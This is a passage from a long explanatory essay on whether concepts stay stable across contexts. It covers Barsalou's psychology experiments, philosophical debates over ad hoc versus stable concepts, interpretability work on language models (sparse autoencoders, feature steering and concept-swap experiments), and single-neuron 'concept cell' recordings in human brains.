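Barsalou also had people judge the same items twice. Their two sets of judgements correlated at about 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and 0.80 after a week or more. He emphasised the change, but the judgements were also quite stable. Suppose that a person's ratings are the sum of three independent parts: what everybody shares, what is peculiar to the person but lasts, and what changes from one occasion to another. The correlation of 0.50 between people then means that the shared part accounts for 50% of the variation. The correlation of 0.80 between a person's own two sets of ratings means that the shared and lasting personal parts together account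 for 80%. Lasting personal differences therefore account for 30%, and the occasion for 20%. This is a rough calculation, and people who remembered their earlier answers would look more stable than they are. Still, it suggests that Ruth and Omar disagree about typical dogs mainly because of lasting differences between them, and less because either of them keeps changing.

Definitions seem to vary more. When Barsalou asked the same people to define words such as "bird" twice, two weeks apart, their definitions overlapped by only about 66%, according to *Flexible Conceptual Representations* (Truman and Kutas, 2024), a review of research on how meaning changes with context. A person who mentions eggs the first time but not the second still knows that birds lay them, but that information didn't come to mind the second time.

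People can also change their judgements on request. Students and professors differed over what was typical, but people were surprisingly good at predicting typicality from another group's point of view. A single stored ranking wouldn't allow this, and Barsalou concluded that concepts are "temporary constructs in working memory that are tailored to current situations". According to the blog post, this theory is very weak because almost any behaviour is consistent with it. That criticism is fair unless someone specifies which information will come to mind in which situation.

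### Properties that come to mind in every context

In 1982, Barsalou had tested his more specific proposal that some properties come to mind whenever a person thinks of a thing, and others only when the context makes them relevant. "Basketball", for instance, might always bring roundness to mind, but floating only when there is water nearby.

In the experiment, as Truman and Kutas describe it, people read a sentence with its subject underlined. A few seconds later they saw a property and had to indicate whether the subject had it. Barsalou expected some properties, such as a skunk's smell, to come to mind regardless of context, and others, such as being able to walk on a roof, to depend on context. Some sentences drew attention to the property, such as one about a skunk that stank up the neighbourhood or a roof that creaked under a repairman. Others didn't, such as one about a skunk under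 a willow or a roof that had been renovated.

A relevant sentence made people significantly faster to confirm that one can walk on a roof, but made no significant difference to how fast they confirmed that a skunk smells. Barsalou took properties like the skunk's smell to form the core meaning of a word. For "dog", barking might be in the core, while being able to pull a sledge might come to mind only with a sentence about snow.

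The experiment is good evidence that some properties depend more on context than others. It is weaker evidence that any property is available in every context, because a sentence about a willow tree is neutral about smell, and a sentence that made smell seem out of place might have slowed people down. Truman and Kutas add that nobody has a rule for deciding in advance which properties belong to the core. Experiments conflict even on shape and colour, which might seem good candidates. In some, reading a word such as "coin" speeds up the response to a word for an object of the same shape, such as "button", only if an earlier task has directed people's attention to shape. In others, shared shape has an effect without that task.

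### The claim that every concept is ad hoc

Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan reject the core altogether. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggested that people construct every concept, category and word meaning each time they use it, so that "no idea is ever the same twice". They developed the claim in a chapter published in 2015. Put together from their abstract and from Truman and Kutas's account of the chapter, the argument goes roughly like this:

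1. A word is a cue that sets off activity in memory. It doesn't point to a finished entry.
2. The activity depends on the cue together with the physical, social and linguistic context.
3. The context is never exactly the same twice, so the resulting concept isn't either.
4. No property has to be active every time, because no property is both necessary and sufficient for belonging to a category. A small sculpture of a tiger is neither large nor furry, yet people rightly call it a tiger.
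5. Some properties become active very often in response to a given word. Anyone who averages over many occasions will find that these look like a core, but the core exists only in the average.

Casasanto and Lupyan replace the stored concept with a body of past experience and a process that draws on it afresh in response to each cue. They think psychologists should explain how so much variation comes to look stable, rather than how a stable concept produces variable behaviour.

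There is plenty of evidence for the second step. In one experiment that Truman and Kutas review, people read about an eagle in the sky or in a nest and then saw a drawing. They were quicker to confirm that the sentence had mentioned the pictured object when its wings were in the position the sentence implied. In another, people read that a man lifted or tuned a piano. Later, the hint "something heavy" was more likely to remind them of the piano if they had read about lifting, and "something with a nice sound" if they had read about tuning. *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, 2026) proposes a similar reinterpretation of research on linguistic relativity, the idea that the language people speak affects how they think. The language a bilingual is currently using would then be one more part of the context. Because this proposal reinterprets existing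 research, it extends the idea more than it adds evidence for it.

The third step needs more care. Exact repetition is a very strict standard, and thoughts can fail it while remaining much alike. Imagine that Ruth knows ten things about dogs and that each comes to mind, independently of the others, on 80% of the occasions when she thinks of a dog. All ten will be active together on only $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of occasions. The chance that exactly the same set is active on two given occasions is

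$$(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)^{10} = 0.68^{10} \approx 2\%$$

By this standard, Ruth would almost never have the same idea twice, but on average 80% of what she had in mind on Monday would be in her mind again on Tuesday. Both sides could use her as evidence. Casasanto and Lupyan could point out that an observer who averaged Ruth's thoughts would report a core of ten properties, even though all ten are rarely present at once. Their opponents could point to the 80% overlap.

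The fourth step supports less than it seems to. Fodor also denied that most concepts have definitions, but he still believed in stable concepts. And a property could come to mind every time without being necessary for membership. Ruth might always think of barking when she thinks of dogs and still know that some dogs never bark.

### Information that arrives by default

The philosopher Edouard Machery holds that people retrieve some information about a thing by default, whatever the context. On his view, a concept is a stable body of information in long-term memory, and context affects what a person adds to it. He and others consider Barsalou's result for skunks a serious problem for Casasanto and Lupyan's ad hoc view, because if all retrieval depends on context, the context should have made a difference. Truman and Kutas agree that the ad hoc view has not yet explained this result.

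They also cite a finding that is difficult for defaults to explain. Electrical recordings from people's scalps suggest that, after a story about a dancing peanut that has fallen in love, they find "the peanut was salted" harder to process than "the peanut was in love", the reverse of the usual pattern. Saltiness is about as closely associated with peanuts as any property, yet a few sentences overrode that association. Machery could reply that readers do retrieve the information about salt, which then conflicts with the story. That is possible, but a default that context can cancel so quickly is harder to distinguish from a very strong habit.

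Mazzone and Lalumera argued in 2010 that concepts can be both stored and constructed. A person can store a stable core and build something more specific around it for the occasion. They also gave the stored information a probabilistic structure, so that some of it is more likely to come to mind. Casasanto and Lupyan similarly hold that a cue activates some pieces of information more often than others, but they deny that there is a core.

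Truman and Kutas build on this common ground. They suggest that researchers stop asking whether a core exists and instead ask how strongly, and with what probability, each property becomes active. In a 2021 experiment they cite, people were fastest to confirm properties that most people mention when describing the thing, slower for those that only some people mention, and slowest for those that hardly anyone mentions. The results showed no sign of a simple division between core properties and the rest. If a shape or colour is only weakly active, some experimental designs would detect it and others would miss it, which could also explain the conflicting experiments.

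The mechanism they favour is Bayesian, which here means that a property's usual importance is combined with its relevance at the moment:

$$\text{weight in this context} \propto \text{usual weight} \times \text{relevance in this context}$$

When 30 people listed properties of cherries, 27 wrote "red" and 15 wrote "round", so redness has a usual weight of 27 and roundness has 15. If a sentence about cherries rolling across the floor makes roundness four times as relevant as redness (an invented factor), the weights become 27 for redness and 60 for roundness. If a sentence about someone's stained lips favours redness by the same factor, they become 108 and 15. The same lasting weights contribute to both results, but the results differ with the sentence.

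Markus Werning and colleagues tested a model of this type in 2019. German speakers read that a woman was preparing a cake buffet or that she was practising for a picture of one, then chose the next word in a sentence about cream. "Whip" goes with "cream" in general, but "draw" suits the story about the picture. A model that combined the usual associations between words with relevance to the story predicted both people's choices and their brain responses better than a model that used only one of these. The result supports the general idea, though predicting a verb falls short of measuring what a person's concept of cream contains. Truman and Kutas acknowledge that graded activation has had little direct testing. Researchers will also need to fix its weights in advance, as the lists of properties allow, because with freely chosen weights graded activation could fit almost any result.

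### A change of use or a change of concept

All of these positions assume that the information that comes to mind is at least part of the concept, which atomists such as Fodor deny. If the concept DOG has no parts and gets its content from a connection to dogs, then Barsalou's experiments measured people's beliefs about dogs, birds and furniture, and how easily they could recall them. On this view, Ruth can judge terriers to be typical dogs this week and sheepdogs next week while using the same concept, and her two judgements conflict only because both are about dogs.

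Barsalou's own results provide a useful example for the atomist. Some of his ad hoc categories, such as things that can float, have an exact condition for membership, yet people rated some members as more typical than others. So a change in someone's typicality ratings doesn't have to mean that they have changed what they count as a member.

This reply blocks the inference from unstable judgements to unstable concepts. But it also leaves the experiments unable to test the atomist's account of concepts, because no pattern of typicality ratings could count against a symbol that has no parts. The atomist's symbol doesn't explain why a sentence about a creaking roof makes one property easier to confirm, or why people give different definitions two weeks apart. Something else must explain these findings, and a defender of ad hoc concepts may feel that psychologists were already studying it.

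Ad hoc theorists, too, have a gap to fill. They have to explain how a new concept of a dog that Ruth builds on Tuesday benefits from what she learned on Monday. Experiments on repeated words show that recent uses leave traces. People were faster to confirm that apples are shiny if they had earlier confirmed that apples are green than if they had confirmed that apples are tart, even after 12 or 18 other trials. Thinking about the color had apparently made visual information about apples easier to retrieve. Such traces must be in some part of memory that Ruth will draw on when she next thinks of the same thing.

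*Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework* deals with this by separating two stages in a concept's existence. The stored concept is stable enough to collect new information, while the concept in use depends on the context. That seems right, and it makes part of the dispute about which stage to call the "concept". It also weakens Casasanto and Lupyan's claim, since the stored concept of a dog, for example, is a lasting item specific to dogs. They could answer that it is only a loose collection of traces with no boundary. Ratings and response times alone are unlikely to settle whether memory is organised that way, because a loose collection and a bounded one could release the same information at the same speed.

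### Communication without identical concepts

If people build their concepts afresh each time they use them, Ruth and Omar will rarely have matching ones, which violates Fodor's publicity requirement. Fodor thought this would threaten both communication and psychological laws, because "thirsty people seek water" would mean different things when Omar and Ruth said it.

Lalumera (2005), in *Are Concepts Public?*, replies that people can share a concept in three senses:

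- **Identity:** their concepts refer to the same thing and represent it in the same way.
- **Similarity:** their concepts refer to the same thing and represent it in similar ways.
- **Same reference:** their concepts refer to the same thing, however each of them represents it.

Fodor's argument requires people to share identical concepts. Lalumera holds that communication can begin as long as people refer to the same thing. When Ruth mentions the Eiffel Tower, Omar may picture it at night while she remembers the queue for the lift, but he knows which building she means. The philosopher Jesse Prinz similarly treats knowing what a speaker is talking about as the minimum for understanding. In a 2004 paper, Andy Clark and Prinz argued that psychology has to explain coordinated behaviour, such as people pointing to the same animal when they say "mule", and that similar concepts are enough to explain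 it.

Fodor objected to the appeal to similarity. He took two people's concepts of a thing to be similar to the extent that the people share beliefs about it. But to share the belief that dogs are animals, they must both have the concept of an animal. If their concepts of an animal are identical, similarity depends on identity after all. If those concepts are only similar, we still have to explain what makes them similar.

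Lalumera argues that similarity between concepts does not require shared beliefs, because it can come from things that are not themselves concepts, such as remembered sights and the ability to tell one shape from another. This stops the regress of explaining similar concepts by other similar concepts, but it leaves open what makes Ruth's remembered sight of a dog similar to Omar's. The appeal to similar sense organs and a common environment is plausible for dogs and colours, but less helpful for mortgages, which people don't recognise by sight.

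Lalumera gives language a larger role in concepts like MORTGAGE and POETRY. People acquire these concepts through words, so they adopt much of what other speakers already associate with them. They also tend to defer to experts, as Omar might when Ruth the vet tells him that hyenas are not dogs. On this account, people can start communicating without similar concepts, and communication then makes their concepts similar enough for psychological generalisations to rely on. Lalumera admits that the explanation assumes people can learn or modify concepts through experience, which a strong believer in innate concepts would dispute.

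Casasanto and Lupyan say that all communication is only "good enough", and everyday talk fits that description fairly well. If Ruth asks Omar to buy a basket for her terrier but says only that it's for a dog, he may picture a wolfhound and buy one that is far too big. She can correct him, and he then knows more about her dog. The correction works only if both of them take the basket to be for the same animal. So even if everything else in their concepts varies between conversations, reference has to stay the same long enough for them to find the mistake.

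## One direction for each concept

If Casasanto and Lupyan are right, nothing is common to all of Ruth's thoughts about dogs. Much interpretability research starts from the opposite expectation about language models, that a model's activations contain some amount of the same direction whenever it processes something about dogs.

Such a direction would recur unchanged, like Fodor's symbol, but it would be distributed over many units. Unlike a symbol, it could also be present to a greater or lesser degree. It would most resemble the part that Hinton and colleagues wanted the patterns for all apes to share.

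*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces. In its weak form, the claim covers many concepts, and in its strong form, it covers everything a network represents. Finding directions for many concepts supports the weak form but could never establish the strong one. In both forms, a concept's direction is normally taken to be fixed only within one layer of the network, since the same concept can have a different direction at another layer. Whether a direction keeps its meaning through a long conversation is a separate question.

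### More directions than units

A layer with 10,000 units can have at most 10,000 directions at right angles to each other. That seems too few for a model that can discuss dogs, wolfhounds, mortgages and the Eiffel Tower in dozens of languages. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent concepts with directions that are only almost at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network can represent far more concepts than it has units.

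Superposition makes concepts interfere with one another. Two directions chosen at random in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, positive or negative. Suppose an activation vector contains 100 concepts other than "dog", each at strength 1. Their contributions to the dog score partly cancel and typically come to about $\sqrt{100}\times 0.01 = 0.1$. If "dog" is also present at strength 1, its score stands out. With 10,000 other concepts active, their contributions would come to about 1 and hide it. Superposition therefore works only if a small fraction of the concepts are active at once. Hinton and colleagues found much the same condition for units that are each used for many words.

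If networks do this, inspecting their units one at a time is no use, because each unit contributes to thousands of directions. Researchers instead need a way to find the directions.

### Taking an activation vector apart

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds activation vectors from a few active features. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

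$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ contains the weights for one feature, so multiplying by $h$ gives every feature a score, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the scores up or down. The function $\sigma$ is often a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The result, $z$, is a list of how strongly each feature is active. The second half, the decoder, uses this list to rebuild the vector:

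$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, $d_i$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector, $b_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts all the weights to keep the following loss small on average:

$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

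The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty for using features, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every $d_i$, which would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector.

For example, suppose a space of two units holds three features, with directions (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.6, 0.8) for French text and (−0.6, −0.8) for danger. The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, and both $b$ terms are 0. If the model reads about a sleeping dog and produces the vector (5, 0), the dog score is 5 and the other two scores are both −3. The ReLU sets the negative scores to 0, leaving strengths of 5, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns 5 × (1, 0) = (5, 0), which exactly matches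 the original vector.

Strengths of 11 for dog, 5 for French and 5 for danger would also rebuild (5, 0) perfectly, because the French and danger contributions add up to (−6, 0), which reduces the dog contribution from (11, 0) to (5, 0). Both descriptions are equally accurate, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the dog-only description has a loss of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the other has a loss of 0.5 × 21 = 10.5, so training favours the dog-only description.

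The method has more trouble when two features are active together:

| What the vector contains | Vector | Scores for dog, French, danger | Strengths after ReLU | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog at 5 | (5, 0) | 5, −3, −3 | 5, 0, 0 | (5, 0) |
| French at 5 | (−3, 4) | −3, 5, −1.4 | 0, 5, 0 | (−3, 4) |
| Dog at 5, danger at 5 | (2, −4) | 2, −4.4, 2 | 2, 0, 2 | (0.8, −1.6) |

For the dangerous dog, the SAE picks the right two features but gives each a strength of 2 instead of 5. Changing the encoder's weights to (1, −0.75) for dogs and (0, −1.25) for danger would give exactly 5 and 5. But for a dog in French text, whose vector is (2, 4), the new dog score would be −1, and the SAE would miss the dog. Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, which makes such interference milder, but the encoder still has to trade accurate strengths against detecting the right features.

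Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts its features should represent. They name the features afterwards, mostly by examining the texts that activate each one most strongly.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in words and pictures

Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial language models. The largest had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at once. The vectors rebuilt from the features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's original vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

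One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations matched the Golden Gate Bridge, and the strong ones matched very well. They had picked the feature for its clear meaning, so it isn't typical. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the feature also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

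The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. If the SAE had been trained on captioned photographs, it might have learned to link words and pictures itself. Since it wasn't, Claude must already have been using much the same direction for both.

Anthropic not only observed the feature but also increased its strength, and Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's and got the answer "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". They argue that such a feature gives the model a basic kind of conceptual understanding, because it unites very different presentations of one thing in a single representation that affects the model's behavior.

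The experiment shows that the direction can push the model towards a topic, but a model can keep mentioning a bridge without reasoning about it. A better test would replace the bridge with another landmark in the model's internal representation, then ask about the landmark's location, colour and age. If the direction carries the concept, all three answers should change to match the new landmark. Later experiments came closer to this test.

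### Parts that work in several languages

In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, finds opposites, such as "big" for "small". They traced its circuits, which are groups of connected features that together produce an answer. Willison (2025) notes that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, features near the model's input and output were often specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were often not specific to any language.

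The researchers also altered the circuits. They could replace the operation, so that the model looked for a synonym instead of an opposite. They could also replace the word it worked on, so that it treated "small" as "hot", or change the language of the answer. The rest of the computation still worked after each replacement. This is much better evidence than the bridge obsession, because the model used the new part correctly. However, some replacements needed about four times the usual strength, which suggests that the features captured only part of what the model was using.

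*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines the same case in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model. It reports some neurons that track the language of the prompt and others that track the meaning of the word in question, whatever the language. The meaning neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the language neurons were most common near the end. This comparison only observed the neurons and did not alter them, but finding them without an SAE makes it less likely that the division comes from the SAE method. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a relative of the SAE that predicts what a network's layers compute instead of rebuilding their activity. It also reports representations that several languages share. Altering a few language features in the late layers changed the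 language of the output, and strengthening features that were already present corrected some of the model's wrong answers.

Other comparisons find that sharing between languages is incomplete. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The models used more similar machinery for languages that mark agreement on the verb than for those that don't, but even that machinery was only partly shared. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that mostly the same components were at work in every language, but the signals passing through them clustered by language. A network can therefore use the same component for two languages but a different direction within it for each. Both papers compare components and signals, so they don't show what would happen if someone altered a shared concept.

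*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent the connections between languages weakly or lose them. If a researcher uses an English-only SAE to look for a dog feature shared across languages and doesn't find one, the model may still have a shared feature that the SAE missed.

### One swap and many questions

The closest thing so far to the landmark test is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. Most of its results concern Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper looks for directions by their effects on what the model may say later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated

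$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change to the activation vector at position $t$ in the text changes the final layer's vector there or at a later position $t'$. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this effect over positions and 1,000 varied prompts, which is meant to remove whatever is specific to one context. Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn final vectors into words gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving a vector along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to say "spider" at some point.

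To swap two concepts, the researchers measured how much of each direction a vector contained and exchanged the amounts. A vector with 3 units of "France" and none of "China" would then have 3 units of "China" and none of "France", and everything else in it would stay the same. When they made the same swap in prompts that asked for France's capital, language and continent, the model gave China's instead.

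They tried this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category and 192 trials in total. The answer that suited the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the swap was twice as strong. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, and it failed most often where the original concept had been only weakly present along its direction. The successes fit the linear view, which predicts a fixed direction that the model can use for several kinds of question. But the method failed in almost half the trials even at double strength, so it cannot have captured everything the model used.

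These directions are designed to affect which words the model produces. More surprisingly, the direction for a word the model never says can also change its answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8". When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, it answered "6", although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across a set of such prompts, swapping the unspoken concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number, and that the swap did not work simply because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

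The swaps also worked across languages. With a Chinese prompt for the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the directions for English "big" and "bigger" were active in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

Only a small part of a concept's overall activation pattern determines what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded the activation vector just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Their word directions accounted for a median of 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance. In another test, the model thought of an item from a category and then named it. Swapping only the part along the word directions brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the other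 93% or so. So two vectors for "dog" may look rather different overall but agree in the part that determines what the model can report, or look similar overall but differ in that part.

The remaining part also affects what the model does. In eight passages of text, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's direction for the name of the passage's language with the direction for another, such as "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. The direction for "Spanish" was active in all these tasks, but only some of them depended on it.

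The model apparently has at least two representations of the fact that a text is in Spanish, one for answering questions about the language and another for writing in it. Similarly, Omar might have one representation of dogs for conversation and another for recognising them. If each concept had exactly one direction, the swap would have changed the writing as well as the answers. The result fits the weaker claim that many tasks can use some of the same directions, while well-practised tasks can use other representations.

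The method covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single token, and it finds little that is meaningful in the first third of the layers. Such concepts may not exist there, or the method may be unable to detect them. Anthropic studied its own models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the technique on an open model.

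### Concepts that don't fit on a line

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane. If the days are equally spaced, Monday could be at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday then both score 0.62 on the direction (1, 0), and no single direction preserves the whole weekly order with Sunday next to Monday. Two directions together preserve it, and moving forward three days is then a turn of three-sevenths of a circle from any starting day.

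An SAE could still give each day its own feature. Monday scores 1 along its own direction and its neighbours score 0.62, so a cut-off of 0.8 picks out Monday. This works as long as all the vectors have the same length. If Tuesday's vector is twice as long, it scores 1.24 and is also counted as Monday. A list of seven features would also leave out the circular arrangement that makes counting days easy. Here a day's identity depends on its position among the other days, much as in Churchland's view.

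Other concepts may depend on a vector's magnitude as well as its direction, as in the "onion" features that Hindupur and colleagues mention. For example, a vector in one direction might mean the first item in a list at magnitude 1, the second at magnitude 2, and the third at magnitude 3. Any cut-off low enough to include the second item also includes the third, so no single cut-off isolates the second. In mathematical terms, the second item is not linearly separable from the others.

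Hindupur and colleagues show that each type of SAE has assumptions of this kind built in. Those with a ReLU work best when a single linear boundary can separate each concept from the rest. Another common type, the TopK SAE, keeps a fixed number of the most active features for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. In experiments with artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that broke their assumptions, and a new design that allowed for these cases recovered some of them. Because the method is best at finding concepts that fit the strong linear hypothesis, a large catalogue of features that each stand for one concept is weaker evidence for that hypothesis than it looks.

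This objection rules out the assumption that a concept can stay the same only by keeping a single direction. It does not affect the weak hypothesis or show that concepts fail to stay the same. A circle representing the days of the week could recur across contexts as reliably as a line could.

### Finding a concept and changing it

Altering a feature that detects one concept may also affect other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on two small language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and subject area. They generated the sentences by rule, so they knew the right labels for each one.

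The SAEs did well by the usual measures, in that most features tracked no more than one of the four concepts and all the concepts were recoverable. But each concept was spread over many features, and simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from the features kept improving until they could use at least ten. If positive sentiment is one concept in the model, the SAE had split it up. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention. By that standard, ten features might be a good account of sentiment, but they would not give it a single direction. An SAE trained from another random seed might also divide the concept differently.

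Mueller and colleagues then amplified the best feature for each concept and measured the effect on the other concepts. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in unrelated ones. For standard SAEs on the larger model, the average score was about 0.25, so the unrelated changes added up to roughly four times the intended change. That sum covers seven to nine unrelated concepts, such as "past tense" or "science", so each changed about half as much as the intended concept on average. A few features were far more selective, and the best scored above 1.

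Turning up two features at once, however, had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other. Mueller and colleagues' explanation is that features can occupy separate parts of the activation space and still influence the same things later in the network. Two directions at right angles therefore do not guarantee two independent concepts. The experiment used only four simple concepts in artificial sentences, which limits how far the result generalises, but concepts ought to be easy to separate under those conditions.

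A direction can also match a concept closely without driving the expected behaviour. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studied pairs of closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, in a multilingual model. In two late layers, 50 SAE features were enough to capture the direction that separates such a pair, with a fit of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1. Yet altering those features at the last token of the prompt did not change which of the two languages the model wrote. The same kind of change with English as the target switched the language in 76% of cases. The paper concludes that whether a representation is compact is independent of whether it affects the output.

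A linear probe would easily distinguish Ukrainian from Russian in those layers, but this would not mean that the model uses the direction. The experiment also does not show that the model never uses it, because the language may have been determined earlier in the text or at an earlier layer, too early for a change at the last token to affect it.

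## Whether the brain keeps one code for one concept

Researchers can record every unit in a language model and alter any direction in its activations. In a human brain, they can usually record only a few dozen cells at a time, and only when a patient needs electrodes for medical reasons. These recordings are still the most direct test of whether anything in a person's brain stays the same when the images change.

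Most recordings of individual cells in the human brain come from people with epilepsy that drugs don't control. Surgeons place electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to find where the seizures start. This region, deep in each side of the brain, includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The electrodes usually stay in for seven to ten days. Fine wires at their tips pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby cells, while the patient looks at pictures or listens to stories.

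### Cells that respond to a person in any form

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes the best-known of these recordings, from eight patients. The researchers began each round of testing with about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. When a picture produced a response, they then showed three to eight different pictures of the same thing. They recorded 993 units, each either a single cell or a few neighbouring cells whose spikes they couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average each of those responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

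The researchers then measured how well each unit's response separated the pictures of one person or thing from all the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They counted a unit as invariant if this score was higher than its scores for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 units passed, with a median score of 0.94. Thirty-eight of them responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

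One unit responded to all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and barely or not at all to the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. Eight units responded to a written name as well as to pictures. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name. That paper uses the term "concept cells" only for those 86, although others use it more loosely. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a cell that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey, her written name, and her spoken name.

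In another case, a patient mistook pictures of the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and one unit responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", so the response followed what the patient took the building to be. Fodor would treat the temple like the fox that makes Ruth think "dog" at dusk. The recording fits that reading, but the unit could also have stood for either building. Ruling that out would require showing that the temple set off the unit only because the opera house did.

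Such cells can also respond when their preferred picture isn't on the screen. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, 2021) studied 61 concept neurons in 12 patients who had to compare pictures. Thirty-three of the neurons responded to other pictures, after a delay, when the task required a comparison with the thing they preferred. Something in these patients' brains recurred across photographs, drawings, names and thoughts of an absent thing, as the argument from images led Fodor to expect.

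### Why one cell is not one concept

The idea that a cell might respond only to one person, such as one's grandmother, is older than these recordings, and neuroscientists call such a cell a "grandmother cell". Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for not claiming to have found any. Some of their units responded to more than one person or object, they had time to show only a tiny fraction of what a patient could recognise, and if a cell did respond to only one concept, they would have been very unlikely to find that concept so quickly.

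A rough calculation supports the last point. Suppose that a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and that each unit responds to exactly one of them. The chance that 94 pictures include the right one for a given unit is 94/10,000, or a little under 1%. With about 47 units per session, one would expect

$$47 \times \frac{94}{10{,}000} \approx 0.44$$

responsive units in each session. The actual figure was 132 units in 21 sessions, or more than six per session. Celebrities and relatives may have more cells than other things do, which would narrow the gap, but it seems likely that most units respond to several things and that the patient happened to see only one of them.

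Recording electrodes reach very few of the brain's cells, so they are unlikely to have found the only cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* proposes that an assembly of cells represents each person. A picture or a name activates part of the assembly, which then activates the rest, much as Hinton and colleagues described for distributed patterns. If this is right, the code for a person is a group of cells whose members also belong to other groups. The group could still function as a symbol if the same cells became active each time.

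Responses to related people are harder to interpret. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Jennifer Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The Oprah Winfrey cell responded somewhat to Whoopi Goldberg. Perhaps these cells belong to the assemblies for both people in each pair, or perhaps seeing one person made the patient think of the other. Timing might help distinguish these explanations, since the concept neurons in the comparison task responded late to pictures that only called for thinking of their preferred thing.

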